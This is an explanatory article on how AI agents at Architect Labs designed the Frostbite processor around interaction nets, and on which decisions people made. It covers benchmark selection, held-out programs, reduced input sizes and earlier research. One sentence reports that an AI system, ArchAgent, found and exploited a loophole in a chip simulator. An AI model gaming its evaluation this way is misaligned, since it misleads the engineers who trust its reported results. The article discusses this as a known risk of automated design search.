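# How AI agents designed Architect Labs' Frostbite CPU, and what people contributed

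## What Frostbite is, and the ideas needed to follow its design

Frostbite is a design for a general-purpose processor, or CPU, the chip that runs a computer's programs. Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, California, announced it on 18 November 2026 and credits the design to its AI agents. These are AI models that plan and carry out many steps using tools such as compilers and simulators. Nobody has manufactured the chip. Frostbite exists as design files, up to and including a final layout, and as results from models and simulations.

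In its announcement, *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), Architect Labs says that its AI agents worked autonomously on every layer of the design, from the compiler that translates programs for the chip to the layout file that a factory would need. The company also says that the agents had no architecture to start from and arrived at hardware structures that people would have struggled to devise. It reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core across 25 test programs. The chip is based on a model of computation called the interaction net, which dates from 1990, as TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) points out, so anything the agents discovered is in the hardware built around that model.

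Ebrahim Hussain and Aaditya Subedi founded Architect Labs. According to *New Firm Emerges from Stealth*, Hussain had worked on custom chips at Apple and Tesla, and Subedi, an AI researcher at Harvard, had worked on using AI to check code. They met at Stanford, where both were building AI systems for chip design, and dropped out to start the company. Their staff includes AI researchers, chip designers and former professors.

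Architect Labs came out of stealth on 18 June 2026 with 24 million dollars of seed funding. Kindred Ventures led the round, and the individual backers included Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*). The founders want to create what they call a "designless" chip industry. Some twenty years ago, contract manufacturers such as TSMC made it possible to sell chips without owning a factory. Architect Labs hopes to remove the need for a design team as well. A customer would bring a workload, meaning the programs it needs to run, and receive a chip that suits them. A processor that AI designed from end to end therefore demonstrates the product the company intends to sell. Architect Labs had already announced Redwood, a chip for running AI models, in August 2026. Its system built Redwood from a specification that two human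 architects wrote. With Frostbite, the company set out to have the agents find the architecture too.

### The stages of processor design

Processor design has several stages, and engineers often return to an earlier one when something does not work. A single operation, adding two whole numbers, can show what changes from stage to stage.

Engineers begin by choosing test programs that represent what the chip's users will run. They fix the size of the inputs, pick an existing chip for comparison, and decide whether to reward speed, low power, small area, or some balance of these. The textbook chapter *Design Loops, Design Spaces, and Architectural Claims* lists the workload (the programs and their inputs) and the baseline (the comparison chip) among the things a reader must know before judging any claim about a design. The choice of programs affects which designs do well. For example, a chip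 with many adders will look good if the programs contain thousands of additions that don't depend on each other, but the extra adders will go unused if each addition needs the result of the one before.

The instruction set comes next. It is the list of operations that the processor offers to software. Designers define it in a kind of manual, which for addition gives the pattern of bits that stands for "add", the places where the two numbers come from, and what happens when the sum is too large to fit. Engineers normally adopt an existing instruction set, such as x86, Arm or RISC-V, because it comes with compilers, operating systems and decades of programs. Another chapter of the same textbook, *What the Architect Owns*, describes the human architect's job in AI-assisted design as deciding which of these agreements stay fixed and which ones the automated tool may change. Architect Labs let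 its agents change the instruction set, and TechSpot notes that software for x86 or Arm machines will not run on Frostbite as a result.

The microarchitecture is how a chip's circuits are organised to carry out the instruction set. Two processors can have the same "add" instruction even if one has a single adder and the other has six. Engineers decide how many instructions the chip can start in each clock tick, whether it must start them in program order, and how much memory to place near the circuits that calculate. They produce block diagrams, a written specification and usually a software model that estimates the chip's speed before anyone has drawn a circuit.

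From there engineers write RTL (register-transfer level) code, in a language such as Verilog, which describes the circuits clock cycle by clock cycle. Registers are small circuits that hold a value from one clock tick to the next. For the addition, the RTL might describe two registers that feed an adder and a third that stores the sum at the next tick. The main decisions are about how much work to fit between ticks. A long chain of logic in one cycle requires a slower clock, while splitting it over two cycles allows a faster clock but delays the answer.

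Verification checks that the RTL meets the specification. It has to happen before manufacture, because a mistake in finished silicon may mean making the chip again. Engineers build test environments that feed the circuits chosen and random inputs and compare the outputs with those of a trusted model. They also measure coverage, the share of the code and of a list of important situations that the tests have reached. Tests cannot try every input even for the addition, because two 64-bit numbers have 2^128 possible combinations. Formal verification can prove mathematically that the circuit gives the right sum for all of them. For Redwood, Architect Labs reported AI-written test environments and formal checks, with coverage above 95% for every block. Coverage does not measure whether the specification itself is right, so people normally judge that, and they also decide when to stop testing.

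The last stage is layout. Software first converts the RTL into logic gates, a step called synthesis. Engineers and their tools then place the gates on the chip's surface, route the wires between them, and check timing and power. The chapter *Loop Patterns Across the Stack* lists these steps along with signoff, the final checks before a design goes to a factory. The result is a GDS file containing the shapes from which the chip can be made. Engineers choose the manufacturing process, the arrangement of the large blocks and the target clock speed. Results after layout are often worse than synthesis predicted, because synthesis can only estimate how long the wires will be. *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Frostbite, on a 7-nanometre process, reached 800 MHz at synthesis and 500 MHz in the final layout.

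### Why conventional processors spend area and power on order

Architect Labs bases its case for a new architecture on extra work that conventional processors have to do. Most programming languages let any piece of code read or change any variable through a shared memory. The finished program lists its instructions in one order without recording which ones truly depend on each other, so the hardware has to work that out again while the program runs.

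Suppose a program writes the number 5 to some memory address and then reads the price of an item. If that address holds the price, the read must wait for the write. Otherwise both can run at the same time. The compiler often cannot tell whether the addresses match, because the write's address depends on data that arrives only when the program runs. A fast modern core therefore contains circuits that hold a large pool of waiting instructions, compare their registers and addresses, start those that are ready, and undo the work when a guess turns out wrong. Designers call this out-of-order execution. The circuits for it take up area and draw power, but they don't perform any of the additions and comparisons the programmer asked for.

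Shared memory creates another problem when a chip has many cores. Each core keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories nearby. If one core changes a value while another holds a copy, the second core must stop using the old value. To ensure this, cores exchange messages under rules called a coherence protocol, and this traffic tends to grow with the number of cores. Architect Labs argues that manufacturers have been pushed toward chips with many cores because single-core speed has largely stalled since the early 2000s, and that deep caches and coherence protocols take up chip area, use power and scale poorly.

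This description fits large server processors, but it fits the core that Architect Labs compared Frostbite with less well. TechSpot reports that this core is an in-order design, similar to the small cores that handle light background tasks in phones. Such a core starts instructions in program order and so has little of the reordering machinery, which means Frostbite's reported advantage over it must come largely from something else.

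### Interaction nets

An interaction net is a program in the form of a graph. The computer runs it by replacing small pieces of the graph until no more replacements are possible, and the remaining graph is the answer. XXIIVV's *interaction nets* explains that nets can express every computable function. They also need no garbage collector, the background process many languages use to clear away data no longer in use.

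*An Implementation Model for Interaction Nets* (Hassan, Mackie and Sato, 2015) gives the standard definition. A net consists of nodes, and each node has a symbol that marks its kind. Every node has one principal port and a fixed number of auxiliary ports, possibly none. Wires join ports, with one wire to a port. Two nodes form an active pair when a wire joins their principal ports. A rewrite rule replaces an active pair with a new piece of net attached to the same surrounding wires. Each pair of symbols has at most one rule.

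Addition in unary notation, where a number is a row of marks, needs three kinds of node. Z stands for zero. S stands for "one more than", so that 1 is S(Z) and 2 is S(S(Z)). Add has its principal port towards the first number, and its two auxiliary ports lead to the second number and to the result. Two rules are enough:

- Add(S(y), x) becomes S(Add(y, x)). When Add meets an S, the S moves out to the result and Add goes on to what lay behind it.
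- Add(Z, x) becomes x. When Add meets zero, both nodes disappear and the second number joins directly to the result.

To add 2 and 1, start from Add(S(S(Z)), S(Z)) and apply them:

1. The Add node faces the outer S of the 2. The first rule gives S(Add(S(Z), S(Z))).
2. Add now faces the remaining S of the 2. The same rule gives S(S(Add(Z, S(Z)))).
3. Add faces Z. The other rule gives S(S(S(Z))), which is 3.

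The 1 did not change, because the principal port of its S faced an auxiliary port of Add, so the S never formed an active pair. Each rewrite involved only two nodes and the wires attached to them. Computer scientists call this kind of rewriting local.

That example had only one active pair at a time, so there was no choice about which to rewrite first. A larger sum, (2 + 1) + (1 + 1), does offer a choice. Its net has three Add nodes, one for each bracket and an outer one that adds their results. The sum needs nine rewrites in total. If the machine performs every available rewrite at each step, the work goes as follows.

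| Step | In 2 + 1 | In 1 + 1 | In the outer sum | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add meets S | Add meets S | none | 2 |
| 2 | Add meets S | Add meets Z | Add meets S | 3 |
| 3 | Add meets Z | none | Add meets S | 2 |
| 4 | none | none | Add meets S | 1 |
| 5 | none | none | Add meets Z | 1 |

Nine rewrites fit into five steps, though no programmer marked the brackets as independent. Neither bracket has reached its final value at the start of step 2, but the outer sum can start then because the first S of the result is already available.

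A machine that did the same nine rewrites one at a time, in any order the net allows, would also end with 5. Each node has one principal port, and each port takes one wire, so two active pairs never share a node. Rewriting one pair therefore removes only its own two nodes and leaves the other pair ready to be rewritten. Each pair also has at most one rule, so its rewrite has only one possible result. Rewriting two active pairs in either order thus gives the same net, and any two complete runs consist of the same rewrites, possibly in a different order. This property is called strong confluence, and *An Explicit Framework for Interaction Nets* (de Falco, 2010) proves it formally.

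Two active pairs can still share a wire, as the outer sum and 2 + 1 do at step 2. Hardware that rewrites both at once has to join the loose ends correctly, so the mathematics does not remove every need for coordination. Salikhmetov (2017), in *A better model of computation for digital physics?*, points out that nets in the model need no global clock to synchronize their steps, but Frostbite is an ordinary clocked chip.

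Nets are also linear, meaning each value is used exactly once. A wire has two ends, one where a value comes from and one where it goes. To use a number in two places, a program must include a node that copies it, and to discard a number, it must include a node that erases it. These nodes add work that a conventional program avoids by reading a variable twice, but they ensure that every value has one owner and no other part of the program can change it unexpectedly. Architect Labs concludes that the chip does not need out-of-order machinery to recover parallel work, and that it can keep data in small memories next to the circuits that use it, without most of the usual caches and coherence traffic.

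The company illustrates the parallelism with the puzzle of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another. A conventional C++ program tries one position after another and backs up when it gets stuck. The interaction net for the same search takes 3,183 rewrites, and the longest chain that must run in sequence is 262 rewrites. An average of about 12 rewrites could therefore run at once (3,183 divided by 262).

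That average describes the program and assumes a machine with enough rewriting units to perform every available rewrite at once. With fewer units the search takes longer, and no number of units can bring it below 262 steps. The average also doesn't mean that the net would finish twelve times sooner than the C++ version, because a rewrite and a conventional instruction are different amounts of work. A net preserves the independence between parts of a calculation but cannot add any. The puzzle is a favourable case because the search that follows from placing a queen on one square is independent of the search that follows from placing it on another. Extra units would not have sped up the sum of 2 and 1, where each of the three rewrites had to wait for the one before it.

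### The chip and its language

Frostbite consists of small processing units called tiles. When a tile runs out of work, it takes some from a busy neighbour, or powers down if no neighbour has any to spare, according to TechSpot. Strong confluence makes these transfers safe, because the result is the same regardless of which tile performs a rewrite, or when. Four tiles in a two-by-two square form a quad, together with four nodes of L3 cache, a larger memory that sits behind the ones closest to the circuits. The design therefore reduces the role of caches but still uses them. The company compared one quad with one conventional core. The quad measures 0.792 square millimetres and the core 0.895, Faisal reports.

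Programs for Frostbite are written in Vine, which TechSpot describes as similar to Rust, a language popular for fast and reliable system software. Vine's project page calls it experimental. Programmers can mix the imperative style, which uses loops and variables that change, with the functional style, which builds programs by composing functions. The Vine compiler translates programs into Ivy, a low-level language of interaction combinators, which are a small fixed set of node kinds that can be combined to build any interaction net. Ivy code runs on a program called the IVM, so people could write and run Vine programs without a special chip.

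Frostbite programmers write in Vine, a language created by people at another company, Tendrils Compute, whatever Architect Labs' agents did on the compiler. Tendrils has four people, is based in Cambridge, England, and is also building a processor around interaction nets. It announced $30 million in funding on 10 November 2026, eight days before Architect Labs presented Frostbite, and had no chip or benchmark results to show then, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Tendrils Raised $30M to Redo the CPU* (2026). Architect Labs recommends an essay by Tendrils as an introduction to interaction nets.

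## What people decided: the goal and the 25 test programs

After Redwood, whose architecture people had designed, Architect Labs began the Frostbite project by asking whether its AI system could make a "novel hardware discovery that radically outperforms human-made designs". This goal gave the team a reason to give up existing instruction sets. If it had only wanted to cut the power use of an Arm core by a tenth, it would have kept the instruction set so that customers could go on running their software.

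The company also decided not to give the agents an architecture, a condition it describes as "zero architectural priors". A prior is an assumption made before looking at the evidence. The phrase covers only the architecture. The agents began by working through research papers and existing benchmarks, and AI models of this kind learn from large amounts of published text, which presumably includes a good deal about processors. The agents also had a target set of programs that the chip should run exceptionally well.

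TechSpot reports that people picked those programs. The company's post fits this, since it uses "we" for the choice of programs and "agents" for the reading and modelling that followed. AI may still have helped the staff draw up the list.

### The 25 programs

The team sorted programs by the way they make their work available to the hardware, and settled on five categories.

Parallel programs contain many pieces of work that can be done at the same time. In a matrix multiplication, for instance, no entry of the answer depends on any other. Staged programs proceed in rounds. A breadth-first search of a network visits every point one link from the start, then every point two links away. The visits within a round can happen together, but each round has to wait for the one before. Sequential programs are long series of steps in which each step depends on the one before. SHA-256, which computes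 a short fingerprint of a file, mixes each block of data into a running result, so block 10 has to wait for block 9. Branching programs choose their next step according to the data they have just read. A program reading JSON, a common text format for data, does this when it reaches a quotation mark or a bracket. Recursive programs split a problem into smaller versions of itself. Mergesort sorts each half of a list by the same method and then merges the halves.

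| Category | Program | What it does | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | gemm | multiplies two matrices | search |
| Parallel | chacha20 | encrypts data | search |
| Parallel | spmv | multiplies a matrix of mostly zeros by a list of numbers | search |
| Parallel | conv2d | slides a small filter across an image | held-out |
| Parallel | radixsort | sorts whole numbers digit by digit | held-out |
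| Parallel | pca | finds the directions in which data vary most | held-out, added later |
| Staged | fft | splits a signal into its frequencies | search |
| Staged | binomial | probably prices a financial option on a tree of possible prices | search |
| Staged | lcs | finds the longest sequence that two texts share | held-out |
| Staged | bfs | explores a network outward from one point | held-out |
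| Staged | emeans | probably k-means, which sorts data points into groups | held-out |
| Staged | lu solve | solves a system of linear equations | held-out, added later |
| Staged | fea | calculates stresses or similar quantities in an object divided into small elements | held-out, added later |
| Sequential | biquad | filters a signal, such as sound | search |
| Sequential | sha256 | computes a fingerprint of data | search |
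| Sequential | huffman | handles data compressed with codes of varying length | held-out |
| Sequential | kalman | estimates a changing quantity, such as position, from noisy measurements | held-out, added later |
| Branching | json | reads structured text | search |
| Branching | randomforest | classifies data with many decision trees | held-out |
| Branching | lz4 | decompresses data | held-out, added later |
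| Recursive | mergesort | sorts by halving and merging | search |
| Recursive | nqueens | places queens so that none attacks another | search |
| Recursive | quicksort | sorts by splitting a list around a chosen value | held-out |
| Recursive | kdtree | organises points in space for quick lookup | held-out |
| Recursive | fib | computes Fibonacci numbers | held-out |

### How the choice of programs shapes the chip

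The choice of test programs determines what a processor is designed to do well. In *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU®2026 on AMD EPYC™ 9755 Processor*, AMD engineers Kashyap, Ramanathan and Bhattacharya (2026) write that the programs used for evaluation partly shape every generation of microarchitecture. The effect is likely to be stronger when agents try many designs and keep those with the highest scores, because any change that raises the score survives, even if nobody meant to reward it.

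Suppose a chip has room for either four simple calculating units, each of which completes one operation per clock tick, or one elaborate unit that works twice as fast as a simple one and draws as much power as all four. A parallel program with 1,000 independent additions takes 250 ticks on the four units and 500 on the fast one. A sequential program with 1,000 additions, each of which needs the previous answer, takes 1,000 ticks on the four units, because only one of them can work at a time, and 500 on the fast one. A search that works correctly will therefore choose the four units if all the test programs are parallel and the fast unit if all of them are sequential, and in both cases it will report that its choice is twice as efficient as the other.

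With one program of each kind, the two chips tie. The chip with four units scores 2 on the parallel program and 0.5 on the other, so its geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two scores) is 1. Adding a second parallel program raises the mean to 1.26, the cube root of 2, although neither chip has changed. Categories with more programs therefore carry more weight in the mean.

This matters for Frostbite because its headline figure, as Faisal reports, is a geometric mean over all 25 programs, so each program counts equally. Six are parallel, seven staged, five recursive, four sequential and three branching. The recursive programs also contain a lot of independent work, since two halves of a list can be sorted at the same time. A chip can therefore gain by doing many things at once in the 18 parallel, staged and recursive programs. The suite also includes hard cases for such a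 chip, and a design that failed badly on them would have a much lower average. But general-purpose processors also run operating systems, databases and web browsers, and none of the 25 is a program of that kind.

The categories reflect a view of what matters in a test program. In *The PARSEC Benchmark Suite*, Bienia, Kumar and colleagues stressed that their programs for multicore chips vary in how much data they keep in use, how they share data, how they coordinate, and how much traffic they send to memory outside the chip. Architect Labs instead varied how programs expose their work. This made finding independent work the main task for a new architecture, but it did not dictate interaction nets, which the agents selected later.

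Some other projects leave the choice of test largely to outsiders. *ArchAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that invents rules for which data a full cache should discard. Its developers broadly followed the setup of the Cache Replacement Championship, a public contest last held in 2017, and could compare their result with the best earlier rule. In *Architecture 2.0*, the textbook that includes *What the Architect Owns*, Janapa Reddi (2026) recalls that machine learning once had a similar problem because nobody could compare its claims, and that shared workloads helped solve it.

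Architect Labs had a practical reason to choose its own small programs. Standard suites consist largely of big programs in languages such as C and C++, and a chip with a new instruction set cannot run them until someone builds a compiler for those languages or rewrites the programs. A small program such as a sorting routine takes far less effort to rewrite. But other chips have no published scores on Architect Labs' suite, so outsiders have little to compare Frostbite's results with.

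### Programs kept back from the agents

The agents could tune the design on the ten programs in the search set. The team kept the held-out set for the final evaluation, to check that the design also worked on programs it had not been tuned for.

An agent could otherwise tailor the CPU to a single program such as SHA-256, which repeats a few patterns of bit rotations. It could add an instruction that performs one of those patterns in a single step. This would raise the sha256 score, and with it the search set's average, but hardly any other program would benefit. The held-out set has no SHA-256, so the instruction would probably not help there. A design with many such additions would therefore do much better on the search set than on the held-out set. Frostbite's reported lead over the reference core was smaller on the held-out programs, at 3.83 times compared with 6.02 times on the search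 set, though the two sets also differ in their mix of programs.

The team split the programs within each category, so every held-out program resembles others in the search set. Mergesort is in one set and quicksort in the other. Gemm and conv2d both mainly multiply numbers and add up the products. The held-out set is a fair test of whether the design carries over to new programs in the same five categories, but a weaker test of how Frostbite would handle software unlike any of these.

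A held-out set also works only as long as nobody acts on its results. If engineers look at the scores, ask for a change to the circuits and measure again, they are tuning the design to the held-out programs, even if the agents never see them. The staff at Architect Labs chose these programs, so any advice they gave the agents could have unintentionally reflected their knowledge of which ones were held out.

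### The five late additions

In the summary of its post, Architect Labs refers to 25 "initially chosen" workloads, but it says further down that it added five of them later: the Kalman filter, PCA, finite element analysis, the LU solve and LZ4 decompression. The initial suite must therefore have had 20 programs, ten in each set.

The company calls the new programs more practical, which seems plausible. Engineers use Kalman filters in navigation and finite element analysis to design bridges and engines, while the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard has few practical uses. Before the additions, the held-out set had only one sequential program, huffman, and one branching program, randomforest. The Kalman filter and LZ4 brought each count to two. The other three additions are parallel or staged.

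Whether the five programs made the test stronger depends on when the team chose them. If the design was already final and nobody had seen how it performed on the held-out programs, adding five unfamiliar programs made the test harder to pass by luck. If the team already knew some scores, it could have picked programs that suited the chip, even without meaning to. Five programs are a third of the held-out set, enough to change the overall result. For example, if ten programs had a geometric mean of 2 and the other five had a geometric mean of 4, the geometric mean of all fifteen would be 2.52.

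To settle this, a reader would need to know when the five programs were added and when the agents last changed the design. It would also help to know who proposed the five, whether the team tried and dropped other candidates, and what the score was on the original ten alone. Faisal lists three of the late programs among those held back but does not mention that they were added later, and TechSpot describes the 25 as a single selection. Neither account gives any sign that the team chose the programs to make the chip look good, but the phrase "initially chosen" is wrong for the five added later.

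### Inputs at one sixty-fourth of the usual size

People also decided how much data each program would process. For the FFT, radix sort and LU kernels, Architect Labs followed SPLASH-2, an established suite of parallel programs, but made the inputs 64 times smaller. A kernel is a short routine that does the heavy calculation in a larger program. The only LU program among the 25 test programs is the late LU solve, so the LU kernel presumably supplies its main step, which splits a matrix into two simpler ones.

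The company's reason is that the regular sizes do not suit exploratory work, in which agents test one change after another and need results quickly. Woo, Ohara and colleagues (1995), in *The SPLASH-2 Programs*, counted 494 million instructions for LU at its standard size, which would take almost 14 hours on a simulator that ran 10,000 instructions a second. The work in LU grows with the cube of the matrix's width, so the same simulator would finish a matrix one eighth as wide in under two minutes.

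The reduction also changes the programs' demands on memory. The table is based on the assumptions that "64 times smaller" refers to the number of data items, and that each real number takes eight bytes and each integer takes four.

| Kernel | SPLASH-2 size | Reduced size | Main data, SPLASH-2 | Main data, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | 65,536 points | 1,024 points | 2 MB | 32 KB |
| Radix sort | about 1 million integers | about 16,000 integers | 8 MB | 128 KB |
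| LU | 512 × 512 matrix | 64 × 64 matrix | 2 MB | 32 KB |

These amounts are for a conventional program. An interaction net may need more room because it has to store nodes and connections as well as numbers.

The cache closest to a conventional core often holds 32 or 64 KB, and the next one holds a few hundred. At the reduced sizes, the data of all three kernels can more or less fit in these nearby caches. At the SPLASH-2 sizes, the data would be many times larger than the nearest cache, and the chip would have to fetch them from larger, more distant memories, which takes longer and uses more energy. Woo and colleagues warn that memory traffic can differ tremendously depending on whether the data a program keeps returning to fit in the cache. Even in 1995, they described their standard inputs as small by the standards of practical use.

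Programs with big memory demands are common in the suites that chipmakers use. Jaleel's *Memory Characterization of Workloads Using Instrumentation-Driven Simulation* found that the most memory-intensive programs in the 2006 version of SPEC CPU, the industry's standard suite, needed more than 4 MB of cache. In the 2026 version, Kashyap and colleagues identified a group of programs limited mainly by how fast data can arrive from memory. The L3 cache is poor at keeping these programs' requests from reaching main memory, even when only one copy is running.

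It is unclear which chip the small inputs favour. They help the reference core, because its caches can hold all the data. But they also leave untested one of the main arguments for Frostbite, that data can be kept in small memories next to the circuits that use them. Small inputs can also put a parallel chip at a disadvantage, because there is less work to divide and dividing it takes up a larger part of the time. *Workload-Driven Architectural Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides, mentions this danger but also warns that problems that are too small can exaggerate the benefit of a new design. Running the same kernels at several sizes would show how Frostbite's lead changes as the data outgrow its local memories.

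### What a record of decisions can show

According to the company and the press, people set the goal, decided not to give the agents an architecture, chose the test programs and their sizes, and split the programs into two sets. People also chose the reference core and built the language in which the agents wrote their specifications. Nearly all of these choices define the problem or how to judge an answer. None is a circuit design, which supports the company's claim that the architecture came from the agents.

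A list like this leaves out most of the daily work. According to Janapa Reddi's chapter *Data, Representations, and Architecture World Models*, a full record of a design project would contain what people intended, what they or their tools tried, which settings they used, what failed, which evidence they accepted and what the architect decided. A later version, *Representations and World Models*, points to missing records of failures and to information that the final paper omits. Architect Labs has published a timeline of the Frostbite project, with its main events and the branches, or separate working copies of the files, that agents created at each stage. A branch shows that agents worked on an idea, but one would have to read the prompt to know whether an engineer had suggested it.

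The agents' first specification ran to 141 pages and was deleted after the first circuit design exposed many bad estimates in it. According to TechSpot, the team deleted it, while the company's post doesn't name anyone. An agent may have found the errors and an engineer merely agreed to start afresh, or an engineer may have read the document, seen that the numbers were impossible and told the agents what to do next. The second case would involve far more human judgement about the architecture, but only notes from the review could show which happened.

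Rejected runs matter for a similar reason. If the staff had started the search several times and developed only the most promising result, that choice would be a human contribution that the timeline of the successful run could not show. Frostbite would also be weaker evidence of the agents' reliability than if it had come from a single attempt.

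## How the agents arrived at interaction nets, and what was already known

After the staff chose the test programs, the agents looked for a general idea to base the chip on. According to Architect Labs, they gathered material from research papers and existing benchmarks, then wrote Python models to compare high-level architecture ideas. They narrowed these down to one, the interaction net, and produced a 141-page PDF about how a chip could use it.

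The PDF described the chip's main blocks, the programming model (the machine as a programmer sees it) and the runtime (which manages a program while it runs). It also included earlier findings and experiments, along with the project's requirements and constraints. Architect Labs calls the document a starting point and says it was nowhere near the final architecture.

One alternative to interaction nets is a dataflow machine, which also doesn't have to rediscover which instructions depend on each other, because each operation starts as soon as its inputs arrive. Another is to leave the ordering to the compiler, which packs independent operations into one long instruction. TechSpot and Faisal do not report which ideas the agents compared, or how close the other ideas came to being chosen.

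### What a Python model can estimate

A Python model of a processor counts the work a chip would do without describing its circuits. An agent can write a simple model in minutes and try many designs on it. *Architectural Claims and Design Loops*, a chapter of Janapa Reddi's textbook, calls such fast models inherently inaccurate but essential for speeding up an AI agent's search.

Such a model needs only two figures. For the five-queens puzzle, they are the 3,183 rewrites in the net and the 262 in its longest chain. If each rewriting unit performs one rewrite per clock tick and never sits idle while a rewrite is ready, the puzzle takes at least 262 ticks, and at least 3,183 divided by the number of units.

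The total number of ticks also has an upper limit. Whenever a unit is idle, the machine is performing every rewrite that is ready, which shortens the longest remaining chain by one, so this can happen on at most 262 ticks. In the worst case, the machine performs at least 262 rewrites on those 262 ticks, leaving at most 2,921 for the ticks when every unit is busy. The total is therefore at most 262 ticks, plus 2,921 divided by the number of units.

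| Rewriting units | Fewest ticks | Most ticks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,183 | 3,183 |
| 4 | 796 | 992 |
| 16 | 262 | 444 |
| 64 | 262 | 307 |

Quadrupling the number of units from four to 16 makes the search at least 1.8 times as fast, but quadrupling it again to 64 makes the search at most 1.7 times as fast. An agent could conclude from this that 64 units are too many for a puzzle of this size, long before anyone had designed a unit.

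The same model can estimate energy use if the agent assigns an energy figure to each rewrite and memory access and adds them up. The estimate can be no more accurate than those figures, which have to come from other chips or from guesses.

### What such a model leaves out

The table assumes that a unit can fetch its nodes, rewrite them and store the result within one tick. If each rewrite needs four memory accesses, sixteen units would need 64 accesses per tick. A memory can handle only as many accesses per tick as it has ports, and small memories usually have one or two. If all sixteen units shared a two-port memory, the chip would complete one rewrite every two ticks and the puzzle would take 6,366 ticks, compared with the model's upper limit of 444.

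Designers can add ports to a memory, but its area grows roughly with the square of the number of ports, because each port needs its own wires in both directions across the memory. They can also give each unit its own memory, but the units then need links between them, since a wire in the net may connect nodes in different memories.

Those links are wires, and signals take time to cross them. A simple model might count one tick for every transfer regardless of distance, but in a real chip the slowest path between two registers limits the clock speed. Frostbite's clock slowed between synthesis and layout, so a program that needed the same number of ticks would take 60% longer. Area estimates can also be too low. If a rewriting unit is twice as large as the model assumed, only half as many will fit.

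Errors like these can change the ranking because they don't affect every candidate equally. A design with many small memories and many links depends more on wires and ports than a design with one large core does, so a model that ignores wires and ports will favour the design with many memories. In *What the Architect Owns*, Janapa Reddi warns against confusing a quick estimate of average power with the evidence needed for a final commitment.

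An automated search can make the problem worse, because it also keeps designs that score well only because of a flaw in the model. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research papers, reports that *ArchAgent*, the AI system that invents cache rules, found and exploited a loophole in a popular chip simulator. ArchAgent's developers say this happened because the simulator's makers had expected only people acting in good faith to use it. The Python models that the agents wrote for Frostbite were probably much cruder than that simulator and had fewer users to notice mistakes.

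### Why the 141-page document was deleted

The document's estimates could be checked once the first RTL was written, because synthesis could give each box in the diagrams a size and a speed. Architect Labs says many of the numbers were "well off", and TechSpot says many were physically impossible.

Human architects also revise their early estimates, so the agents' wrong numbers at this stage are not a serious failing. Discarding the whole document is less common. One likely reason for doing so is that agents take much of their information from project files, and an agent that opened the PDF a month later could have treated an impossible figure as a requirement.

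However, the agents kept the interaction net, which they had chosen by comparing rough models. If the figures that put it ahead of the other ideas were among the bad ones, the comparison needed rerunning with better figures, and neither TechSpot nor Faisal mentions a second comparison. Frostbite's later results suggest that the idea was workable, but they can't show whether one of the rejected ideas would have done better.

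TechSpot's statement that "the team" deleted the document is weak evidence that a person made the decision. The article relies on the company's post, which doesn't name anyone, and "the team" may only be TechSpot's paraphrase.

### What researchers had published before Frostbite

The agents could have read more than three decades of work on interaction nets. Yves Lafont, a French mathematician, introduced them in a 1990 paper, and *Δ-Nets* (2025), a paper on the same kind of system, credits him with the idea. Later researchers built programming languages on it, and XXIIVV lists one by Ian Mackie and another by Shinya Sato.

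*An Implementation of Nested Pattern Matching in Interaction Nets* (2010) cites growing evidence that a compiler could use nets to run a sequential language in parallel, even where the original program had no parallelism. Architect Labs makes much the same point when it says that nobody had to rewrite the five-queens program to get the parallel work. *Towards a GPU-based implementation of interaction nets* (2014) described running nets on graphics processors, which contain thousands of small calculating units. Some nets allowed hundreds of thousands of rewrites at once, while others were inherently sequential. *Parallel Evaluation of Interaction Nets* (Mackie and Sato, 2016) reported further experiments. In 2017 Salikhmetov listed locality, linearity and strong confluence as properties of the model, and Architect Labs bases its case on similar properties.

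The best-known recent software of this kind is HVM2, a program that runs nets on ordinary chips. Its developers' own summary, which *A Really Great Talk on Robot Brains* (2025) reproduces, gives these speeds:

| Hardware | Threads (streams of work running at once) | Rewrites per second |
|---|---|---|
| Apple M3 Max processor | 1 | 400 million |
| Apple M3 Max processor | 16 | 5.2 billion |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics processor | 32,768 | 74 billion |

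Sixteen threads on the Apple chip ran 13 times as fast as one, so the parallelism of nets works in practice on suitable programs. But conventional chips suit nets poorly. Caches work best when a program reads neighbouring addresses, but the nodes of a net can be scattered across memory. Graphics processors run threads in groups that follow the same instructions, so they lose time when rewrites in the same group need different instructions.

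A chip built for interaction nets was therefore a fairly obvious next step for people in the field. By June 2024, Higher Order Company, the startup behind HVM2, had predicted online that nets would lead to "massively parallel runtimes and processors". *inet processor*, an undated web page, starts with the overhead of moving data across a chip and settling conflicts in shared memory, then sketches a rewriting machine in code. In 2025 an engineer was publicly looking for co-founders to build an interaction-net processor. The engineer planned to store values as close as possible to where the chip uses them, leave out out-of-order circuits, and let a growing calculation spread to neighbouring cores. Frostbite has all of these features in some form, including tiles that take work from busy neighbours.

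Engineers had also built hardware for graph reduction, a related method in which a computer evaluates a program by simplifying a graph. Research on it goes back to the 1970s. Engineers largely gave up on special machines for it because these took years to build, while ordinary processors kept getting faster. Interest returned with FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. The Reduceron project used one to run programs in the functional language Haskell. *Massimult* (2024), which treats the Reduceron and HVM as forerunners, proposes a parallel CPU that works by a form of graph reduction. These designs differ from Frostbite, but the idea of rewriting graphs in hardware was already familiar.

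### Tendrils Compute and the Vine language

The closest precedent is Tendrils Compute, the Cambridge company behind Vine, the language Frostbite programmers use. Vine was public by March 2025, when InfoQ's *New Programming Language Vine Based on Interaction Nets* (2025) described it. Its compiler could already read a program, check its types, simplify its loops and branches through several intermediate forms, and produce a net in the low-level language Ivy. Agents that settled on interaction nets in 2026 could therefore find a free, working compiler for fairly ordinary programs, rather than having to write one before they could test anything.

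Tendrils had also made its hardware plans public before Architect Labs presented Frostbite. By September 2026, the website of F4 Fund, an investor, described the company as designing a new general-purpose architecture that would scale to thousands of cores, and gave the locality and parallelism of interaction nets as the reason. Chaturvedi (2026), in *Tendrils Raises $30 Million in Seed Funding Led by Benchmark*, reported the same aim on 10 November. Nexithon Technologies reports that the UK Sovereign AI Fund was one of eight co-investors in the round.

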